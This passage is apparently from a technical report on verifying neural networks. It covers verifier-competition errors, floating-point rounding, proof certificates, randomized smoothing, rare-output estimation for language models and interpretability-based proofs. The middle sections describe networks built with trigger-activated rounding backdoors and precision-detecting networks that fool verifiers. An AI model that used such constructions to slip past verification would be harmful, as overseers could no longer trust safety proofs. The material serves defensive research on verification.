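Ladner and colleagues explain that a true property can appear false if the rules allow a counterexample to lie slightly outside the permitted region or to fall slightly short of breaking the output condition. As a compromise, they decided that in 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly inside the input region. If it also breaks the output condition exactly, it can overturn a rival's proof. If it falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, it still earns full points but doesn't count against anyone else.

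Two programs can receive full points for contradictory answers. In a benchmark of 50 cruise-control tasks, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, one more than the number of tasks, at least one property counted as both true and false.

Most of the errors in 2026 came from Agate, a new program that made 955. Its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that prepared them for submission. Such a bug is serious for the user but very different from a false proof. NeuralSAT had 94 errors and nnenum had 58, mostly on safeNLP. The published totals don't separate invalid counterexamples from false proofs.

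α,β-CROWN had one error, on SoundnessBench, where it solved the other 59 tasks. One error in 3,165 answers is an excellent record for software of this complexity. But the count includes only errors that somebody could detect, and a false proof is hard to detect when no other program can find the counterexample.

### Why a correct proof can fail on a computer

A proof normally treats a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a computer rounds the result of each multiplication or addition. The 32-bit numbers that many networks use keep about seven significant digits.

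Because computers round, the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds away each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A layer in a large network adds thousands of products for each unit, and graphics processors divide this work among many circuits. A different processor or software library may add the products in a different order and get a slightly different result.

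In an ordinary network these differences are usually tiny, and they matter only when an output is very close to the limit. But verifiers and attackers look for these cases. A gradient search that stops at its first violation will often stop just past the limit, where a change of hardware can reverse the result. This is how a counterexample could work on a team's computer and fail on the organisers'.

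The difference can be large in a network designed to exploit rounding. Suppose someone adds a chain of three units to the example network from the earlier sections. The first always outputs 1, the second adds 100,000,000 to it, and the third subtracts 100,000,000 to give a result r. The network then adds 10 × (1 − r) to its original output y.

With real numbers, r is 1 and nothing is added to the output, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output never exceeds 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, the available numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000. This makes r 0 and raises the output by 10 for every input. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, the network behaves as the proof predicts.

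A single test on the deployed version would expose this fault. An attacker could make it much harder to find by making the rounding error appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated such a backdoor in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, and the verifier they attacked missed it. They could disable this backdoor by making very small changes to the weights, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

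Verifiers can also be wrong about ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard searched for inputs near the point where a classifier's answer changes. They found misclassified images in regions that a complete verifier had certified as safe.

In these attacks, rounding errors in the verifier, as well as in the network, can cause a wrong verdict. A careful verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so its final range is certain to contain the real-number result. PyRAT's developers say it does this on ordinary processors, though it also uses graphics processors for larger networks.

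*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that a verifier can be wrong even when the range it computes contains the real-number result, because the deployed network's output may differ from that result. The paper presents networks that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. To guarantee its verdict, a verifier would have to consider every order of operations that the deployed system might use, which takes far more computation.

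An easier precaution is to require a safety margin. If a verifier proves that the correct label's score always exceeds the others by at least 0.01, rounding errors of a millionth cannot change the answer. But a developer must know how large the errors can be. In the modified example network, a proof that the output never exceeds 2 leaves a margin of 0.5 below the limit of 2.5, which is too small because the rounding error is 10.

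### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and have bugs, apart from any problem with rounding. The most direct way to find these bugs is to test the verifiers on tasks with known answers.

One such benchmark, SAT ReLU, is built from logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Its designer generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, then translated each into a network that has a counterexample only if the puzzle has a solution. In 2026, four programs answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors and CORA made one.

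SoundnessBench uses networks trained to contain counterexamples that gradient search has trouble finding. Most verifiers run such a search first, and if it finds a counterexample, a fault in the code that produces proofs can go unnoticed. For 2026 the benchmark also included properties that appear to be true. Five programs, including CORA, each received credit for 14 proofs. NeuralSAT had eight errors, while CORA had none, after 18 false proofs the year before.

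Tests like these take relatively few resources to run, but a verifier that passes may still have a bug that appears only with another type of layer or a larger network. The puzzles are also very different from the networks people want to verify, so a good result on the puzzles is only indirect evidence of how a verifier performs on practical tasks.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate would let users check a "holds" verdict, as they can already check a counterexample. The verifier would record each step of its proof, and a much simpler program would check the steps. Users would then need to trust only that checker, whether a large team, a student or an AI agent wrote the verifier.

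A certificate for the claim that y never exceeds 2.5 in the original example network could list the four combinations of active units, each with the sum that limits y. For example, when only the first unit is active, y equals x1 + x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2. The checker has to confirm that the list includes every combination and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the check.

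Finding a proof can take a long search. The certificate needs to contain only the steps that worked, but it can still be very large. Reluplex needed an average of 1,240 splits for property φ3 of the ACAS Xu networks, and each final case needs its own argument. In deeper networks, a certificate must also justify the limits on units in the earlier layers. Recording all this slows the verifier and takes storage, and exact fractions take longer to process than rounded numbers.

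Some verifiers produce certificates, but the competition does not yet require them. The reports on the 2025 and 2026 editions describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. Certificates would expose false proofs like the 30 on SoundnessBench. They would not show that a proof holds for the deployed network, because a certificate about real numbers is correct even if rounding on the computer that runs the network changes its output.

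### Verifying the code that runs

To close that gap, an analyst can verify the program that carries out the network's calculations, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs, each with a property to check. Some of the programs contain a single activation function or layer, and others a complete network.

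The researchers used the collection to evaluate eight general software verifiers, which model computer arithmetic instead of real-number arithmetic. Such a verifier could find the fault in the modified example network, because r is 0 in the C program. It could also find faults unrelated to the weights, such as a mistake in a layer's code.

Accounting for rounding makes the problems much harder. With real numbers, a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and verifiers depend on this to settle many inputs at once. Rounding breaks each piece into a huge number of tiny steps. The largest networks in the collection have 170,000 parameters, while VGG16 has about 800 times as many.

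A proof about C code also applies only if the deployed system performs the same operations in the same order. Some compiler settings allow the order of additions to change, and a graphics processor would normally run different code. A developer who wants to rely on such a proof has to choose specific software and hardware and keep to them, and may have to give up some speed. The organisers of the 2026 competition similarly specified one version of the software and one type of processor for checking counterexamples. This made the results repeatable, but they point out that a result very close to the limit could still change on another system.

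## Probability statements from samples and from weights

Verifiers can prove little about networks as large as language models, and random tests that find no failures put only a loose upper limit on how often rare failures occur. Several methods produce probability statements that are stronger than a count of passes and need less computation than a proof. Some get more information from sample runs by choosing carefully what to randomise. Others estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it.

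### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the difficulty of verifying a large image classifier by building a new classifier from it. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. If f is the original network, called the base classifier, the ideal smoothed classifier is

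g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + e) = c) is largest

where e is Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ in every pixel.

A small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the share of copies in each class cannot change much. Let p be the probability that f gives the most frequent answer to a noisy copy. If p is above 50%, g gives the same answer after every change to x that is shorter than

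R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve's area into a number of standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 97.7%.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues work out which base classifier, among all those with the same p, has the largest fall in probability under a given change to the image. Its classes meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. Moving the image a distance d towards that boundary lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. If p is 97.7%, a change of length σ lowers it to 84%, and a change of length 2σ lowers it to 50%, at which point g may switch to another class. The proof doesn't depend on the internals of f, so f can be a network of any size or type.

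Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a tester estimates it from samples. If f gives the same answer for 100,000 noisy copies, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule lets the tester state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence, even if f gives the same answer for every possible image and the true radius is infinite. A million samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

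The certificate therefore combines a proof with a statistical test. For a given p, the theorem covers every change an attacker could make within the radius. But the estimate of p depends on random samples, so there is a chance of up to 0.1% that the radius is too large.

The guarantee also applies only to g. The base classifier f may still give a different answer after a tiny change to the image, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g and run f many times for each decision. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per photograph, a decision took 0.15 seconds, and the program returned no answer for 12% of photographs because no class was clearly ahead. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker could also look for image changes that make the program return no answer more often.

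They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a 50-layer network as the base classifier. Each row of the table uses the noise level that worked best for that radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified within the radius | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 allows one pixel value to change by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixel values to change by 8 steps each. More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. In 2019, no other method with a guarantee had worked on full-size photographs.

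### What other statistical certificates cover

Conformal prediction also provides a guarantee from samples and needs only black-box access. Suppose a developer has 999 questions with known answers and gives each right answer a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to it. For a new question, the method returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the 950th lowest of the 999 scores. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The returned set therefore contains the right answer with at least 95% probability, even if the model is poor, although a poor model's sets are larger.

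The 95% is an average over questions. If one question in 20 were medical and the set missed the right answer to every medical question, the guarantee would still hold. It would not hold for questions that an attacker chose, because they would not come from the same source.

Estimates for language models can randomise the query, the words sampled in reply, or both. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes recent methods that differ in which of these they randomise. Angell and colleagues (2026) fix one query and estimate how often repeated sampling would produce a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. This method takes far fewer samples than waiting for the unaltered model to fail. Dorman and colleagues (2026) also study complete answers,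 using a random walk through possible texts to reach the rare ones.

| Method | What varies at random | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean random tests | The inputs | The failure rate on the same distribution |
| Randomized smoothing | Noise added to one input | Every change to that input within the radius |
| Conformal prediction | The calibration questions and the new question | How often the returned set contains the right answer |
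| Angell and colleagues | The model's words in reply to one query | The probability of a harmful answer to that query |
| Jones and colleagues' forecasts | The test queries | The worst query in a larger random set |

Of these, only randomized smoothing covers inputs chosen by an attacker, and it covers only those close to a given example. It also relies on numeric inputs that can change by small amounts. Because words cannot change this way, a version for text needs a different kind of random change and a different theorem.

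### Rare outputs of small language models

Researchers need cases in which they know the true value to test how well an estimate of a tiny probability works. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created such cases with three small transformers, of one, two and four layers. The models always output the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score, so only the input was random. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, mostly drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish text or Python code.

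The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens that the model produced with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They tested how well each method estimated these probabilities using the computing time of 65,536 runs. Random testing with that many runs would almost always miss a given token.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target output more common. Each sampled input that produces the output is then weighted by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the input's probability in the original distribution and Q(x) its probability in the new one. An input that is 1,000 times as likely in the new distribution gets a weight of one thousandth, so the estimate is right on average. One method used gradients to favour tokens that make the output more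 likely, treating each position separately. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that together make the output more likely.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, could estimate the probability even if no sampled input produced the target token. For each sampled input, it recorded the model's internal values just before the output and split them into two parts, one in a direction that leads to the target token and one containing the rest. It then paired every part of one kind with every part of the other, treating the two parts as independent, and calculated the share of pairs that would produce the target. Since n inputs give n² pairs, 65,536 inputs would give about 4 billion.

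Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat random testing. Of the two, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the target output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability, 1 in 2^256. Finding a backdoor's secret trigger is a similar problem. Wu and Hilton therefore kept working on methods that don't search for inputs, even though importance sampling had done better in their comparison.

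Parulekar and Liu criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The score was undefined for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a developer would not know these probabilities, because the methods are meant to estimate them.

Parulekar and Liu used a score that accepts estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also introduced a method based on multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of internal values, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

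When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition overtook the new method because its estimates tend to be too high. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm would do more harm. The new method relies on a simplified model of how the internal values are distributed, which caused some severe underestimates.

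These results come from trained networks, but the task was much easier to define than real misuse. A developer could block a single unwanted token. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long answers or actions in the world.

### The matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which aims to estimate a model's failure rate from its weights. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. The team wants a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from a network's structure instead of from sample runs.

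The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain from analysing the network with a program that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one random input in a million. If the analysis shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Random testing would need roughly 10^18 runs to measure this, but about 3 million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. The result depends on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

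The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, sets a standard for such methods. A tester who averages a network's output over N random inputs gets an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. The principle holds that, for every kind of network, there is a mechanistic estimator that

- takes no longer than N runs of the network, up to a constant factor
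- has an expected squared error of at most V/N.

The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network. This explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and it does not have to make sense to a person, unlike the explanations that other researchers look for.

An explanation could satisfy this version just by stating the answer. The center therefore requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for a short explanation to list the answers. Another version also requires that a program can find the explanation by monitoring training, in about the time that training takes.

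The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 for each of 100 random inputs. A tester would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would add only the 100 observed values to its total and leave its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until an explanation justified changing it. The rule is meant to prevent a model from getting a low estimated failure rate merely by behaving well on the tested inputs.

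In general, the center aims only to match sampling, because some facts about a network have no short explanation. Suppose a network has ten yes-or-no inputs and its output for each combination is effectively random. Finding the exact average output requires checking all 1,024 combinations, so an estimator with time to check 512 can do only slightly better than random testing.

For rare failures, matching sampling is also a weak requirement. If a failure has probability p, estimating p from N random runs gives a squared error of about p/N, while an estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p². The zero estimate is therefore at least as good whenever N is at most 1/p, which is a billion runs for a failure rate of one in a billion. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about the chance of guessing a lock's combination, where an estimate of zero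 is very accurate in absolute terms and takes no work. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on all networks to do much better on highly structured ones, such as trained networks, but the principle does not guarantee this.

The conjecture is bold even for common events. It would imply, for example, that a program given suitable information about how two chess networks were trained could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play.

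### How cumulant propagation works

The center's most developed example is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feedforward network in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The task is to estimate the average output of a given network when its inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

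The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, a series of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the values depart from one. The user chooses the highest order to track, K. For K = 2, the steps are:

1. Start with the inputs, whose averages are 0, variances 1 and covariances 0.
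2. For a layer with weight matrix W, calculate the averages of the units' totals as Wμ and their covariances as WΣWᵀ, where μ and Σ are the averages and covariances from the previous layer.
3. Treat each total as a bell curve and calculate the average and variance of its ReLU.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of totals by the probabilities that the two units are on, which gives the approximate covariance of their outputs.
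5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then apply the last weights to the averages.

Step 2 is exact for the values it receives. The errors come from steps 3 and 4, because after the first ReLU the values no longer follow bell curves.

The method gives the example network's exact average for such inputs because the network has only one hidden layer. The totals x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are uncorrelated, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The ReLU of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s has an average of s/√(2π), which is 0.564 here, so the average of y is 1.128. Averaging 10,000 random runs would typically give an error of about 0.012.

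Suppose the network has a second hidden layer containing one unit, ReLU(h1 − h2). The difference h1 − h2 has mean 0 and variance 1.363. Treating it as normally distributed gives the estimate for K = 2, an average output of 0.466. The true average is 0.399. The distribution of h1 − h2 is not normal, since h1 and h2 are both zero for a quarter of all inputs. A first correction for the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.442.

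The error is so large because the layer has only two units. In a wide network, each total is the sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units in each layer. This required refinements such as calculating every unit's variance exactly, without which the error did not shrink as networks got wider.

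Tracking higher orders takes more computation. A layer of 256 units has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants, although many are equal by symmetry. The fastest version stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n.

### Gains over random sampling

One run of a network of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer, and a squared error of ε² requires about 1/ε² runs, so random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε². The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, and only for fairly small errors, with ε² at most of order 1/n². It also assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, though the researchers expect they can extend the proof.

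The tests used ReLU networks with random weights, with about 17 billion sample runs of each network to establish the true averages. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers (about 330,000 weights), the method beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the gain was about 1,000-fold. With eight hidden layers, the fastest versions did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

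The advantage was greater for rare events. In another test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if a unit's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs, which give little information about probabilities below 1 in 5,695. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

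These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to a lack of serious effort to optimize the program for hardware.

### From random weights to trained networks

The theorem bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, but not the error for any particular network. If somebody chose the weights to mislead the method, its estimate could be badly wrong, and the calculation would not show the error. Bound propagation, by contrast, gives limits that always hold.

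Accuracy also gets worse with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experimental results roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by 8 for K = 3. The error of random sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

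Training causes a more basic difficulty because it can create the kind of high-order pattern that the method leaves out. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network's weights stopped being random during training. The center hopes to add information about which high-order cumulants matter, updated at each training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, but it had not solved even that case.

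The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposes learning the distribution of inputs from examples but analysing the model only through its weights. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, while nothing has shaped users' questions for that purpose. For instance, if the inputs followed a bell curve with an unknown average, an analyst could estimate that average from a sample and use the weights to calculate the network's response to the whole curve. The center has done little work on harder cases.

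According to the same account, the center wants to watch training instead of analysing only the finished weights because of a result most cryptographers believe is possible: a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code is no more useful than observing its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no feasible analysis of them alone could find a hidden failure, but a record of how they developed might still help. The researcher also says that the center has not yet found a non-trivial example of a network or other computation with learned structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

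*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) also concerns random weights and gives exact formulas for higher cumulants, including for ReLU networks. These cumulants describe how outputs vary from one random network to another, so they cannot replace an estimate of how a single network behaves across its inputs.

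## Explanations of the algorithm a network has learned

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm a network has learned and describe it in terms a person can follow. The estimates in the previous section don't need to be understandable in this way, but a person who understands the algorithm can work out where it will go wrong and whether it is the one the developers wanted.

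### A network that adds by rotation

The best-known success involves a very simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and return the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. Hours on a clock add in the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

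The researchers concluded that the network treats numbers as angles:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)).
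4. It adds up the results for five frequencies and returns the c with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. A single frequency would barely separate it from some wrong answers. When a is 100 and b is 50, the right answer is 37. With k = 14 alone, 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

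Several findings supported this account. The weights that convert numbers into internal values follow waves at a few frequencies. The weights that turn the 512 hidden units into scores match a sum of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55%. The formula in step 3 explains 95% of the variation in the scores.

The researchers also altered the network to test whether it behaved as the account predicted. When they replaced the outputs of 433 hidden units with simple formulas, each using one frequency, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently making the predictions worse overall.

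Looking inside the network also revealed a change that test results had not shown. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose abruptly. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric method had been forming since about pass 1,400.

### Observed values and derived statements

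Much of this evidence comes from running the network. To learn what the hidden units compute, the researchers ran the network on every pair and recorded the units' outputs. This is dynamic testing with white-box access, and most interpretability results come from this kind of testing. It gives the tester more information about each run, but no direct information about untested inputs. Static analysis would use the weights to work out what the units do for all inputs. The ten waves in the final weights are a static result, because the weights are the same for every input.

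The example network shows how recorded values can mislead. Suppose a researcher records h1 and h2 only for pairs in the right quarter of the square. There, both units are always active and y equals 2 × x1, so the researcher concludes that the network doubles its first input. The weights show that this is false in the other three quarters.

This hardly matters for modular addition, since a computer can run the network on all 12,769 pairs. But those runs prove the network's accuracy without any explanation of its algorithm. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that the 2023 account described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turns one into the other.

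Yip and colleagues studied similar transformers that add modulo 59 instead of 113. The hidden layer has to turn waves of one frequency into waves of twice that frequency, and they found that it does so by approximating the area under a curve. Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle, and the weights determine its width and position. Because the slope of the curve is never more than 2, the top of a rectangle cannot be far from the curve. Adding up the largest possible gaps gives a limit on the error for all pairs of inputs, without running the network on any of them.

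In the main network, this limit was 48% to 70% of the average size of the area, depending on the frequency. The actual error, measured by running all 3,481 pairs, was only 3% to 5%. The limit is therefore very loose, and it covers only one layer, so it does not prove that the network's answers are right. But the time needed to calculate it grows only with the size of the layer, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the largest number.

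The closer analysis also showed that an earlier explanation was incomplete. Zhong and colleagues had proposed a formula for the scores of such networks, under which the right answer would score only slightly higher than the others for some pairs of inputs. Their formula explained 86% of the variation in the scores, while the formula from Nanda and colleagues' network explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which help with those pairs.

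### How an explanation shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of the algorithm a network has learned to prove how accurate the network is. They trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all as a check. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

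The transformers solve the task with attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the network copies the number that receives the most. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, the 40 gets more than 60,000 times as much attention as the 31.

Each proof consists of a mathematical argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any transformer of this design, the result of the calculation never exceeds the true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular network's weights. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

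The longest proof runs the network on every input and uses no explanation. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the network answers 40 for every input that contains 40, ends in 31 and has no other numbers except 12, and that it does the same with 7 in place of 12. Then it must also answer 40 for 12, 40, 7, 31. The calculation therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers, which makes little difference because order hardly affects these networks.

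Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The network's attention scores form a 64-by-64 table dominated by one simple pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number receiving attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can use it in place of the table if the proof includes a worst-case bound on the error from whatever the pattern leaves out.

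| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace the attention table with its main patterns | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Consider two numbers at a time, with cruder limits on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

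The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof slightly further reduces the proved accuracy a great deal. One short proof used a crude bound for a part of the network that barely affects the answers, and it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Researchers can also use these figures to judge explanations. Among proofs of the same length, proved accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores more closely matched the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

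Unlike the robustness proofs in the verification competition, which mostly cover small boxes around examples, these proofs cover all possible inputs. But they only bound average accuracy, so a network proved to be 95.3% accurate could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs, and an attacker would search for those errors.

### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues wanted to shorten the proofs further, but small unexplained errors prevented this. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and simplifying the finished table causes only a small error. To save more work, a proof would have to simplify each matrix separately and never multiply them out. Each simplification again causes only a small error, but a proof with no information about how these errors combine must assume that they reinforce each other. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger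 than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

The problem gets worse as the number of steps grows. If a calculation multiplies 100 numbers and each may be 1% too high, the result could be 2.7 times the true value. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel and the result is typically off by about 10%. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest aiming for estimates that hold in typical cases instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this approach in its attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification.

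### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they fix the outputs of the rest of the network, often at 0, and check whether the circuit still gives nearly the same answer as the full network. They usually check only a limited set of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the answers stay close for every input in a region.

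The researchers start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. The ordinary version of the search removes a component if the output stays within a set tolerance on three test images. The certified version removes it only if a verifier proves that the output stays within the tolerance for every image in a small box around each of the three. For the proof, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network, give both halves the same input and compare their outputs.

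Both versions were tested on four small vision networks. The components are single units in the digit classifier. In the other three networks, they are filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image.

| Network | Components | Kept by ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the boxes | Kept by certified search | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
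| Small colour pictures | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Road signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits match the network throughout their boxes, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the ordinary search. For the digits, the boxes allow each pixel value to change by only 0.01. The ordinary search took less than a second on average. Its circuits matched the network on the images the researchers tried, but most of them failed on some very similar input.

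The percentages depend on how strict the test is. The digit circuits had to keep the correct label's score within 2 points of the network's. When the researchers required only that the correct label keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the circuits from the ordinary search passed.

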